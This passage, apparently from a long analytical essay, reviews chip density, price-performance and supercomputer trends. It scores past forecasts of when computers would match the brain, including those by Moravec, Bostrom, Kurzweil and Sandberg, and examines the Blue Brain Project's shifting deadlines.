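| N5 to N3E | about 1.6 times for logic | 3-nm family from 2022 |
| N3E to N2P | 1.2 times for logic, 1.15 times for a whole chip | 2-nm family from late 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | up to 1.10 times for a whole chip | 2027 |
| N2 to A14 | more than 1.2 times for logic | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | same design in 6% less area | 2029 |

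Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 has slipped from 2026 to 2027. If A14 arrives on time, logic density will have risen by a little over 20% in two to three years, a rate that doubles density about once a decade. The step from A14 to A13 implies a doubling time of about eleven years. Chip makers can still sell products with more transistors by using more silicon, but the extra silicon costs money, so this doesn't make computing cheaper the way shrinking transistors did.

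Moore's original claim was about the cost of a component, which doesn't necessarily fall when density rises. A chip made with N2P holds about 15% more transistors in the same area than one made with N3E. If a finished N2P wafer costs over 15% more than an N3E wafer, each transistor becomes more expensive.

On-chip memory has shrunk more slowly than logic. This fast memory, called SRAM, sits beside the processing circuits so they don't have to wait for data from other chips. In TSMC's 7-nm generation, an SRAM cell that stores one bit took up 0.027 square micrometres, according to SemiWiki. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.021 for both the 5-nm and 3-nm generations, and about 0.0175 for the next generation, N2. From 7 nm to N2, the memory that fits in a given area therefore increased by only about half, whereas doubling with each of the three generations would have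 increased it eightfold.

Slow progress in on-chip memory matters for brain simulations because they spend so much time fetching synapse data. At N2's density of 38 megabits per square millimetre, storing the 600 terabytes of connection lists for 10^14 synapses in on-chip memory would take more than 120 square metres of silicon. Ordinary memory chips are much denser, but using them means moving each synapse's data from one chip to another.

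### How much computing a dollar buys

The timing argument uses the trend in price-performance, which has held up far better than density. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing power of the AI processors sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about 17 years, with a range of 14 to 23.

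Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling about every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found slower growth, with doubling times of 2.07 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning and 2.95 years for the top graphics processors of their day.

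These figures measure peak speed, not the speed of real programs, and Epoch AI notes that memory, networks and software can make a large difference to the performance a buyer gets. Nvidia's prices also include its profit, so a change in its margin would alter the trend without any change in technology. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI used what Google paid its suppliers for the TPU but what customers paid Nvidia for the GB300. The series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include any effect of the 2026 memory-chip shortage on prices.

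Density now takes about a decade to double, so it can explain only a small part of this growth. The rest has to come from other sources, such as changes in chip design. The long history of Moore's Law doesn't show whether those sources can keep contributing for another 17 years.

### The largest machines and their power

People also use "Moore's Law" to describe growth in the speed of the world's fastest computer. The usual source is the TOP500, a list published twice a year since 1993, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The leading machine passed 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997, 10^15 in 2008 and 10^18, or exascale, in 2022. The top speed doubled about every 1.1 years from 1997 to 2008 and about every 1.4 years from 2008 to 2022.

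Growth in the top machine's speed has since slowed further. The leader in June 2026 was LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that was new to the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflop/s (about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s), roughly twice that of the first exascale machine four years earlier. The end of Dennard scaling also shaped LineShine's design, which uses almost 13.8 million processor cores running at only 1.55 gigahertz. This is the slowest clock in the top ten, as TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the main processors in the other nine machines at 1.8 to 3.1 gigahertz.

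The November 2026 list had the same top ten. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever, although the speed needed to reach the lower ranks still rose. That speed had been growing slowly for some time. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) uses data from the lists to show that the speed of the machine in 500th place rose from 2.13 to 2.57 petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s) between June 2024 and November 2025, a rate at which it would double in about five years. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose much faster, from 8.21 to 14.99 exaflop/s, so most of the new capacity was in a few very large systems.

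But the list is incomplete. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) points out that it covers only machines whose owners submit a result, and most companies with large AI clusters don't. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, is not in the top ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the site's peak is about 1.5 × 10^21. The best result on the TOP500's lower-precision test is El Capitan's 16.7 exaflop/s, about a ninetieth of that. Measured results are always below the theoretical peak, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

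Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, much faster than price-performance improves, because buyers are spending more. The slowdown on the TOP500 may therefore partly reflect who is buying the hardware, and it is weak evidence that nobody can build a larger machine. A forecast of the largest computer available for AI based on the list would be badly wrong.

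LineShine draws about 42 megawatts and performs 52 billion operations a second per watt. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 list performed 73 billion, and the three most efficient machines were the same as six months earlier. AI chips perform more operations per watt because they use numbers with fewer bits. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that an H100 reaches 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt and that the efficiency of the leading AI chips has doubled about every two years.

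Under Dennard's original rule, with a new generation every two years, the energy of one switch would have halved every 16 months. Shrinking transistors at constant voltage would have halved it only every four years. The efficiency of AI chips has improved at a rate between these two, so much of the improvement must have come from something besides smaller transistors. The difference in efficiency between LineShine and the H100 is large enough to decide whether building a computer to match a high estimate of the brain's computing is feasible. A computer performing 10^21 FLOP/s would need about 19 gigawatts at LineShine's efficiency, the output of many large power stations. At the H100's efficiency, the chips would need about 0.7 gigawatts, provided that 16-bit numbers were precise enough.

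### Dependence on factories

These trends continued because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next, not because of a law of nature. Mollick describes Moore's Law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies used the forecast to set production goals and then took their success as proof of the law. In Brooks's example, every maker of memory chips knew when the market would expect the next size, and computer designers could plan products around parts that did not exist yet.

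The same regularity made it hard for unusual designs to compete. Brooks cites the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, two 1980s computers with novel architectures that grew out of MIT research. Ordinary chips improved so quickly that they soon overtook both. Graphics processors were the main exception, because games needed more speed than ordinary processors could provide. If conventional chips now improve more slowly, a new architecture has longer to earn back its cost, which somewhat strengthens the case for hardware breakthroughs.

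Brooks put the cost of a chip factory at about $7 billion several years ago. Cost already affects how finely manufacturers choose to print. TSMC has no plans to use the newest lithography machines, called High-NA, in any process up to 2029, and Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 "1.3nm" & A12 "1.2nm" Nodes For 2029* (2026) attributes this to their price. If that is right, at least one economic limit on density has arrived before the physical one.

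In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern argues that states could feasibly delay brain emulation by jointly regulating chip factories. Emulation needs enormous computing power, which requires further progress in chips. That progress depends on advanced factories, which are few, expensive and impossible to hide from a government. Gwern leaves open whether states should do this, because slower economic growth would itself cause terrible harm.

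Readers raised several objections, including the most common one to regulating any technology, that production will move underground. The reply was that a chip factory, unlike a drug laboratory, needs billions of dollars and a vast clean building, and the essay seems right about this. Another reader doubted that slower chips would have the intended effect. Delaying emulation was meant to let researchers design an artificial intelligence from scratch first, but they also need fast computers, so slower chips might delay both. Others pointed out that better computers help design drugs and so protect people against other dangers.

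The best objection came from a reader named Dmytry, who argued that a few billion dollars for a factory is cheap, since many customers would pay ten times as much for chips if they had to. gwern replied that Intel's most expensive processor on sale at one large retailer cost only $1,050, which suggested that chip makers could not charge much more. Later evidence supports Dmytry. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's figures, and buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone. With that much demand, expensive factories are a weaker obstacle than they appeared when gwern wrote. Regulation could still stop a factory even if customers were eager to pay for it.

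The essay's first premise is also less secure than it was. Sandberg and Bostrom's corrected figure for emulating a brain as a network of simple spiking neurons is 10^19 FLOP/s, and machines of about that speed already exist. If that level of detail is enough, restricting new factories would come too late to keep the necessary computing power out of reach. The restrictions could delay emulation much longer if it has to include the electrical state of every piece of every neuron, which takes 10^22 FLOP/s, or the chemistry inside the cell. Even then, owners could make up part of the shortfall by connecting more of their existing chips.

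## Dating brain-scale computing by extrapolation

Adding the wait from the timing formula to the year of the starting figures gives a date:

arrival year = start year + doubling time × log2( requirement ÷ present computing at the chosen price )

The 1998 forecast by Moravec makes a convenient example. His requirement was 100 million MIPS, and his price was $1,000. Home computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Most cost more than $1,000, but suppose that $1,000 bought that much. Computers then fell short by a factor of a million, and log2(1,000,000) is 19.9, so they needed about twenty doublings. His paper reports that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Each rate gives a different date:

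- 24 months: 1997 + 2 × 19.9 = 2037
- 18 months: 1997 + 1.5 × 19.9 = 2027
- 12 months: 1997 + 1 × 19.9 = 2017

Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" suitable computers would appear in the 2020s. That date implies a doubling time of roughly 14 to 20 months, somewhat longer than the 12 months he had just reported.

### How far an error moves the date

A tenfold error in the computing requirement changes the number of doublings needed by log2(10), or 3.3. That moves the date by 5 years if the doubling time is 18 months and by about 8 years if it is 30 months. Carlsmith's range for modelling the brain's signals, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, covers four factors of ten, so it spreads the date over 20 years at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one. Moving from Moravec's 10^14 to the 10^22 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for the electrical state of every piece of every neuron adds 40 years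 at the faster rate and 66 at the slower one.

An error in the doubling time changes the predicted wait proportionally. In the example above, replacing 18 months with 30 moves the arrival from 2027 to 2047, even though the estimate of the brain's computing power stays the same.

Sandberg and Bostrom measured growth by "decade time", the time a quantity takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.3 doubling times. They estimated that the processing power a dollar buys in ordinary computers, measured in MIPS, has a decade time of 5.6 years, with a range of 3.5 to 8.7. By their formula, $1 million would buy 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2045 if the decade time is 3.5 years, and in about 2102 if it is 8.7 years.

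### The hardware forecasts

Moravec made at least four forecasts, raising his estimate of the computing power required while lowering the assumed budget. In the 1970s he put the brain at about 10^12 operations a second. He recalled in 2004 that he had first allowed an imagined Apollo-style programme ten years to connect a million of Intel's new microprocessors, and that by the end of the decade he expected a supercomputer to be ready in about twenty years. His book *Mind Children* (1988) raised the requirement to 10^13 and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he raised it again to 10^14. From the first forecast to the last, the requirement rose a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, while the budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, or more than 20 halvings. The change in budget therefore moved the forecast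 date about three times as far as the change in the computing requirement.

Moravec's forecast hardly changed between 1999 and 2008, although some accounts say he later lengthened it. In the 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots*, he expected closing the gap to take 30 or 40 years, which implies arrival in 2029–2039. In the 2008 update, published in Scientific American, he expected it to take another 20 or 30 years, which implies 2028–2038. Both ranges are later than the 2020s forecast in his 1998 paper. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, cites the estimate from the update, which she dates to 2009.

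Neither article's predicted wait fits the growth rate it reports for the 1990s, when computing power for a given price doubled every year. The 1999 version describes a millionfold gap and predicts a wait of 30 or 40 years, but yearly doubling would close that gap in 20. The 2008 version describes a 10,000-fold gap, or 13.3 doublings, and its predicted wait of 20 to 30 years implies a doubling time of 18 to 27 months. The slower growth implied by these predictions was the better guess. The 1999 version mentions an Apple laptop with more than 500 MIPS for $1,600, and the 2008 version mentions one with about 10,000 MIPS for $1,099. Computing per dollar had therefore risen about 29-fold in nine years, doubling about every 1.9 years.

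Bostrom asked when the world's best supercomputer would be powerful enough, regardless of price. He started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and assumed doubling times of 12 and 18 months. He estimated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's requirement of 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper estimate of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Calculating from his starting speed and doubling times gives dates up to two years earlier, so he seems to have rounded cautiously. He also allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines, and thought that Moore's Law had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

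In a later version of his argument, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he uses a doubling time of two years but still expects supercomputers to reach the upper estimate before 2019. Doubling at that rate from the 1997 machine would give 2030. The earlier date makes sense if the calculation starts from 10^15 operations a second in 2005, which is what IBM had planned for its Blue Gene supercomputer.

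Kurzweil set a higher computing requirement than Moravec at the same price. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain, at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by about 2020. His 2001 essay moved the date to about 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the requirement to 10^16 and returned the date to about 2020.

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each level of detail, both assuming a budget of $1 million. They got one by extending the trend for ordinary computers and the other by extending the faster trend for supercomputers.

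| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network of simple neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each piece of each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

The supercomputer column contains a mistake about price. It starts with Roadrunner, the Los Alamos machine that passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million. By the formula in the appendix, $1 million bought only about 10^13 FLOP/s that year. A consistent calculation delays the dates by about seven years, to 2015, 2026, 2041 and 2052. Correcting the spiking network's requirement to 10^19 delays its date by almost four more years, to 2030.

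The dates in the other column may be too late, because the extrapolation starts from ordinary computers, at about $430 per billion operations a second. According to a footnote, consumer graphics processors already cost 20 cents for the same speed by some estimates, and emulation could be far cheaper if it ran on them. The price difference is a factor of about 2,000, so at that column's growth rate, switching to graphics processors would make every date 21 years earlier.

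### Forecasts of intelligence

Most of these writers also predicted when machines would think, and readers often confuse that date with the one for brain-scale computing. Some later critics of *Mind Children*, for example, treated 2010 as Moravec's forecast for human-level AI and counted it as a failure. Others replied that the passage concerns the power of a $10 million supercomputer if the rate of improvement continued. The second reading fits the text better. But the book also contains the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and it predicts that machines will surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

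Moravec's own summaries do not settle the matter. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) wrote that his 1988 book had predicted "humanlike performance" from $10,000 computers in forty years. His 2004 account gives the same forecast in operations per second. He used both measures because he expected ability to follow hardware closely. In the preface, he explains that he dated four generations of robots, comparable to lizards, mice, monkeys and people, by matching each animal's brain to the expected growth of computing. His date for the last generation stayed at about 2040. Elon University's archive of predictions records him saying in 1995 that by around 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people, and both magazine articles give 2040 for a robot with human intellect.

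Hans Moravec's nearer dates are an early test of whether robots' abilities keep up with hardware. In 1999 he thought 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to a guppy's brain, would be enough to guide robots reliably through unfamiliar places, and he expected such robots in less than a decade. By 2008 a laptop was ten times that fast, but the first dozen robots sold by his company, Seegrid, followed routes that a person had shown them. His 2008 article raised the guppy estimate to 10,000 MIPS. He had a reason to revise it, because the new figure is closer to the roughly 6,700 MIPS that his retina calculation implies for a brain of a tenth of a gram. Still, a forecaster who raises the hardware requirement whenever robots fall short can never discover that the obstacle was something other than hardware.

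Bostrom distinguished more sharply between when hardware would reach brain scale and when superintelligence would arrive. His 1998 paper outlined a case for expecting superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, in the first third of this century. In 2008 he added that he had not meant to deny the case against this, and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Supercomputers had already passed the lower of his two hardware requirements by 2008. Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, most recently in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

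### When computers reached each estimate

The hardware forecasts are easier to score, as long as the precision of the arithmetic is specified. Lux, a new American supercomputer, has a little over 4,000 AMD processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflop/s with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaflop/s with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflop/s with 4-bit numbers. At these precisions, each processor performs about 8 × 10^13, 5 × 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second, respectively. Going from 64 bits to 4 multiplies the speed by 126, which is about seven doublings, or twelve years at a doubling time of 1.7 years.

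The gain from lower precision depends on the chip. LineShine has no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, and IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it runs only 3.6 times as fast on a mixed-precision test, at 7.92 exaflop/s.

An AI processor can cost about $30,000, so the figures for $1,000 of computing come from dividing a processor's speed by its price in thousands of dollars. This gives 10^13 operations a second for the V100 in 2020 and 3 × 10^13 for the H100 in 2023. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, the H100 figure would reach roughly 10^14 by the end of 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card released in January 2025 at $999, performs over 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, though only about 5.6 × 10^13 on 32-bit numbers. All of these are peak speeds, and the prices exclude the rest of the computer.

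In the next table, the dates after 2026 assume that computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Operations per second | Largest machine, 64-bit | One AI processor | $1,000 of AI hardware, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2002 | 2016, 16-bit | about 2020 |
| 10^14 | 2005 | 2017, 16-bit | about 2025 |
| 10^16 | 2011 | by 2026, 4-bit only | about 2037 |
| 10^17 | 2018 | not yet | about 2043 |
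| 10^19 | not yet | not yet | about 2054 |
| 10^22 | not yet | not yet | about 2071 |

AI data centres, which the table leaves out, have reached much higher speeds at 16-bit precision. In *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), ITPro reports Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest sites have the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s, which comes to about 2 × 10^21 operations a second. All 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks together have the equivalent of 15.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second. Running an electrical model of every piece of every neuron in one human brain in real time would take more than half the combined peak speed of these 96 sites.

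With these dates, the forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Hardware | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | supercomputer | about 2000 | 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | about 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | largest machine | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
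| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | largest machine | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 | not yet; about 2039 at the present rate |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 | not yet; about 2037 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | not yet; early 2030s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^22 | $1 million | 2033 or 2068 | not yet; about 2054 |

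Moravec's and Bostrom's forecasts were fairly accurate. A cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech met Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers. It performed over 10^13 operations a second and cost about $6 million. Kurzweil's dates for cheap hardware were much too early. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had expected it to buy around 2020. Counting 8-bit operations would roughly halve the shortfall.

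So far, the outcome for the spiking network has fallen between Sandberg and Bostrom's two trends. For the least detailed model in their table, the trend for ordinary computers, which gave the later date, was too slow. Under that trend, $1 million would buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023, but V100s provided that much for about $100,000 in 2020.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs

Grace asked what it would cost to rent a brain's worth of computing for an hour, rather than in what year a fixed budget would buy it. Hardware in 2015 cost about $3 for each billion operations a second, or about $10^-13 per hour for one operation a second if the machine lasts three years. She converted Moravec's estimate from MIPS to FLOP/s with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to past computers, and got 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would cost $3 an hour. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s would cost $1,000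 an hour, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates would cost from $100,000 an hour for the spiking network to $1 trillion for a model with small molecules.

At the end of 2025, the same billion operations a second cost about one cent, at 16-bit precision. At that price, Moravec's brain would cost about a cent an hour, Kurzweil's about $4 an hour, the spiking network about $400 an hour at the printed requirement of 10^18, and the electrical model about $4 million an hour. These figures cover only the processors, not electricity, buildings or networks. The price had fallen about 300-fold in under eleven years, slightly slower than the tenfold drop every four years that Grace had assumed. She calculated that the spiking network would become as cheap as a person paid $100 an hour in 2027, and the electrical model in 2043. At the present rate, those dates become about 2029 and 2052.

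Grace also disputed Moravec's price of $1,000. A $1,000 machine that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than the worker it replaces could earn. She thought that somebody would build such a machine once it cost about $1 million, roughly what a person paid $50 an hour would earn by working day and night for three years. On a 40-hour week, the figure would be nearer $300,000. Either way, Moravec's threshold seems far too low for an employer. At the present rate of price decline, a threshold of $1 million would be reached 17 years earlier than one of $1,000.

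A developer might pay much more for a computer than an employer would, because software produced on one expensive computer can run on many cheap ones. Moravec recognized this in his 1998 paper, where he expected large factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of those in the robots, to do the training and pass the results on to every robot. By his numbers, the training machine would need to perform about 10^17 operations a second. Such a machine existed in 2018, seven years before $1,000 bought enough computing power to run the trained software. His objection to using a $20 million computer to make one artificial human fails if the same work makes a million of them.

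### Right dates for the wrong reasons

A correct date does not confirm the reasoning behind it, because errors in the inputs can cancel out. Moravec's 1998 paper suggested that the doubling time, already down to a year, might shrink further, but it lengthened. Had he strictly applied a one-year doubling time, he would have predicted 2017 and been about eight years early. He was also extending a trend for general-purpose computers, but graphics processors doing low-precision arithmetic met his target. With 64-bit numbers, even one of the AMD processors in Lux performs fewer than 10^14 operations a second.

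Bostrom's first version defined Moore's Law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. Clock speeds stopped rising in about 2007, but the largest machines still reached 10^17 operations a second within his range of dates because their builders used far more processors. He had noticed this shift by 2000, when he wrote that Blue Gene would get its power from "massive parallelism" and that the useful measure was how much computing a fixed sum could buy. IBM had planned for Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 operations a second by around 2005, but it had reached only 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005.

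The forecasts were much less accurate about memory. By Moravec's ratio of memory to speed, his $1,000 machine should also have had 100 terabytes. Each AMD processor in Lux has 288 gigabytes, so holding that much would take almost 350 of them, although just one exceeds his processing requirement fiftyfold at 8-bit precision. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking network. At that price, memory would cost about 12 cents per gigabyte, but ordinary memory chips still cost dollars per gigabyte.

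## The Blue Brain Project's ten-year promise

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil forecast when a suitable computer would exist, but Henry Markram was trying to build a simulated brain to run on one. On 1 July 2005, his institute at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM. Markram (2006) wrote that the project aimed to simulate the brains of mammals with a high level of biological accuracy and, ultimately, to study how intelligence emerges. In 2009 he told an audience that his team could build a human brain within ten years. That promise depended on progress in both computing and neuroscience.

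### Building a column of rat cortex

The project began with a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres high, containing about 10,000 neurons. Columns are similar throughout the cortex, so Markram thought a good model of one could serve as a template for the rest. He chose two-week-old rats because brain tissue is easiest to see at that age and his laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of neurons, mostly in rats of that age.

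To build the column, the team planned to start with the three-dimensional shapes of real neurons, repair the branches damaged by slicing the tissue, and generate varied copies of each type. Software would then add ion channels, the proteins that let charge in and out of a cell, and adjust them until each model neuron fired like a real one. At roughly a day per neuron, the adjustments would have taken about 10,000 days, but Markram expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to finish them in one day.

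The software then placed the neurons in their layers and found every point where one neuron's axon touched another's dendrite. It moved and rotated the neurons until the contacts matched statistics from real tissue, then turned some of the contacts into synapses, 10 to 50 million in all. Finding the contacts took more computing than running the finished column. Because the software worked from statistics, the column has typical connections, not those of any particular rat.

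Markram could have used simpler point neurons instead. He estimated that the same computer could simulate up to 100 million of them, about as many as a mouse has. But he objected that a simple model can do the right thing by the wrong method, because there are always many ways to engineer a function. He dismissed other groups' simpler simulations for similar reasons, and Dartmouth's *Building a Brain* quotes him describing IBM's cat-scale simulation as "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity".

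The team had trouble with data before computing power became a problem. Published measurements of ion channels came from experiments with inconsistent methods, and many contradicted one another. Markram told Lehrer that the computer was "just churning out crap". The team therefore made its own measurements, using hamster cells engineered to produce one type of channel at a time. A robot recorded from the cells day and night, collecting about ten times as many data points a day as an efficient technician.

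The column was running by early 2008. When the team applied simulated electrical pulses to it, groups of neurons began to fire together, although nobody had programmed them to. Markram (2012) adds that spikes travelled back and forth between the layers, as they do in slices of living brain, and that the activity continued after the stimulation stopped.

### A laptop for every neuron

Simulating a single neuron takes about a laptop's worth of computing, according to Markram (2009), in *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at the TED conference in Oxford. A column therefore needed 10,000 laptops, which IBM could fit into a machine the size of a refrigerator. The project's Blue Gene had 8,192 processors and a peak speed of 22.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Divided among 10,000 neurons, that comes to

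22.4 × 10^12 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron.

Most of this computing simulates the compartments that make up the neuron's branches. For each compartment, the program repeatedly solves equations for the voltage and for the flow of charge through several types of ion channel. It also simulates the neuron's thousands of synapses.

Assigning one neuron to each processor kept the design simple. The processor acted as the neuron, and messages between processors acted as spikes, each arriving after a delay that depended on how far it had to travel. But in 2006 Markram wrote that each processor could handle up to ten neurons, which would allow the same machine to simulate 100,000. He thought software improvements could bring such simulations "close to real time", which implies that they were still slower than that.

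### The dates Markram gave

The first dates were distant or vague. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Mission to build a simulated brain begins* (2005), a summary of a New Scientist report, the project's second phase would take at least a decade. In that phase, the team would copy the column thousands of times to make a whole neocortex and eventually the rest of the brain. In February 2006 Markram wrote that a model of the entire brain at the cellular level would "probably take the next decade", though he allowed that he might be wrong by a decade or two. In May he said in a talk at Boston University that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime". In Boston he was describing a more ambitious goal, a biologically accurate replica of the human brain, so the statements conflict less than they seem to.

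By 2008 the dates were closer and more definite. According to IBM, EPFL planned to have a functional model of the human brain by 2015. A complete rat brain was supposed to take two years. In March, Lehrer reported that Markram expected to model a complete human brain on a single machine in "ten years or less", provided computing speeds kept growing exponentially and energy efficiency improved. Markram left out these conditions at TED in July 2009. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED.

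The deadline then kept slipping. *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2014), a profile that predates the European Union's 2013 decision to fund Markram's next project, gives the turn of the decade as the date for a fully functioning human brain model. A chart in Markram's 2012 article puts a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain in 2023. In a little over four years, the date for the human brain had moved from 2018 to 2023 and the date for the rodent brain from 2010 to 2014.

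### How fast computers had to improve

In 2006 Markram wrote that computing power would have to increase about a millionfold to simulate 100 billion neurons in as much detail as the column. In 2009 he put the requirement at 20,000 times the best machine of the day, and in 2013 he told Wired that he needed 100,000 times the power of his own machine. The first two estimates both come to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is a million times the speed of his Blue Gene and 20,000 times the 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s of Roadrunner, the fastest computer in mid-2009.

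The day after the TED talk, Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about dubious scientific claims, published his own estimate in The NESS's *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009). He divided the brain's 100 billion neurons by the 10,000 in the column and concluded that simulating a human brain would take 10 million supercomputers. He wrote that reaching that much processing power would take 36 years if it doubled every 18 months. The required 23.3 doublings would take 35 years, so he probably rounded up to 24. His factor is ten times Markram's because he assumed one neuron per processor, whereas Markram's figure matches a machine running ten neurons per processor.

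| Estimate | Increase needed | Doublings | Doubling time needed to finish in ten years | Wait at one doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novella, 2009 | 10,000,000 times | 23.3 | 5.2 months | 35 years |
| Markram, 2006 | 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 6.0 months | 30 years |
| Markram, 2013 | 100,000 times | 16.6 | 7.2 months | 25 years |
| Markram, 2009 | 20,000 times | 14.3 | 8.4 months | 21 years |

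All of these estimates require growth much faster than Moore's Law. Even a doubling every 13 months, the rate for the fastest supercomputers from 1997 to 2008, would have been too slow. A forecaster who used Markram's 2009 figure and assumed a doubling every 18 months would have predicted a brain simulation in 2030.

In his 2006 paper, Markram relied on better algorithms and specialized chips as well as faster standard computers. He expected the algorithms to reduce the computing requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reconfigurable chips might then run up to 100 times faster, and chips designed specifically for simulating neurons another 10 to 100 times faster. The most optimistic estimates multiply to a ten-million-fold gain, which is why he thought it possible in principle to simulate a human brain "even with current technology". That plan needed a hardware breakthrough in specialized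 chips, but the machine at the centre of Kushner's profile was a newer Blue Gene with a peak speed of 56 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Markram's later estimates of the computing needed were much lower. In 2012 he wrote that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to model a rat brain of 200 million neurons at the cellular level, and that a human brain of 89 billion neurons needed an exascale machine. That is about 5 million FLOP/s per rat neuron and 11 million per human neuron, compared with 2.2 billion in the laptop comparison. The estimated requirement per neuron had fallen by a factor of 200 to 450 in three years, while the fastest supercomputer had become only ten to fifteen times as fast. Better software and accepting a slower simulation could each explain part of the difference.

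Computers did not improve fast enough for the 2009 promise. The fastest machine passed 10^17 FLOP/s in 2018, about a hundred times the speed of Roadrunner. LineShine, the leader in 2026, is about 2,000 times as fast as Roadrunner. The top speed therefore doubled 11 times in 17 years, or once every 18.6 months, so Novella's assumption about growth was almost exactly right. Reaching 20,000 times Roadrunner's speed would still take ten machines like LineShine. If the top speed keeps doubling only every four years, as it has since 2022, a single machine will reach that level in about 2039.

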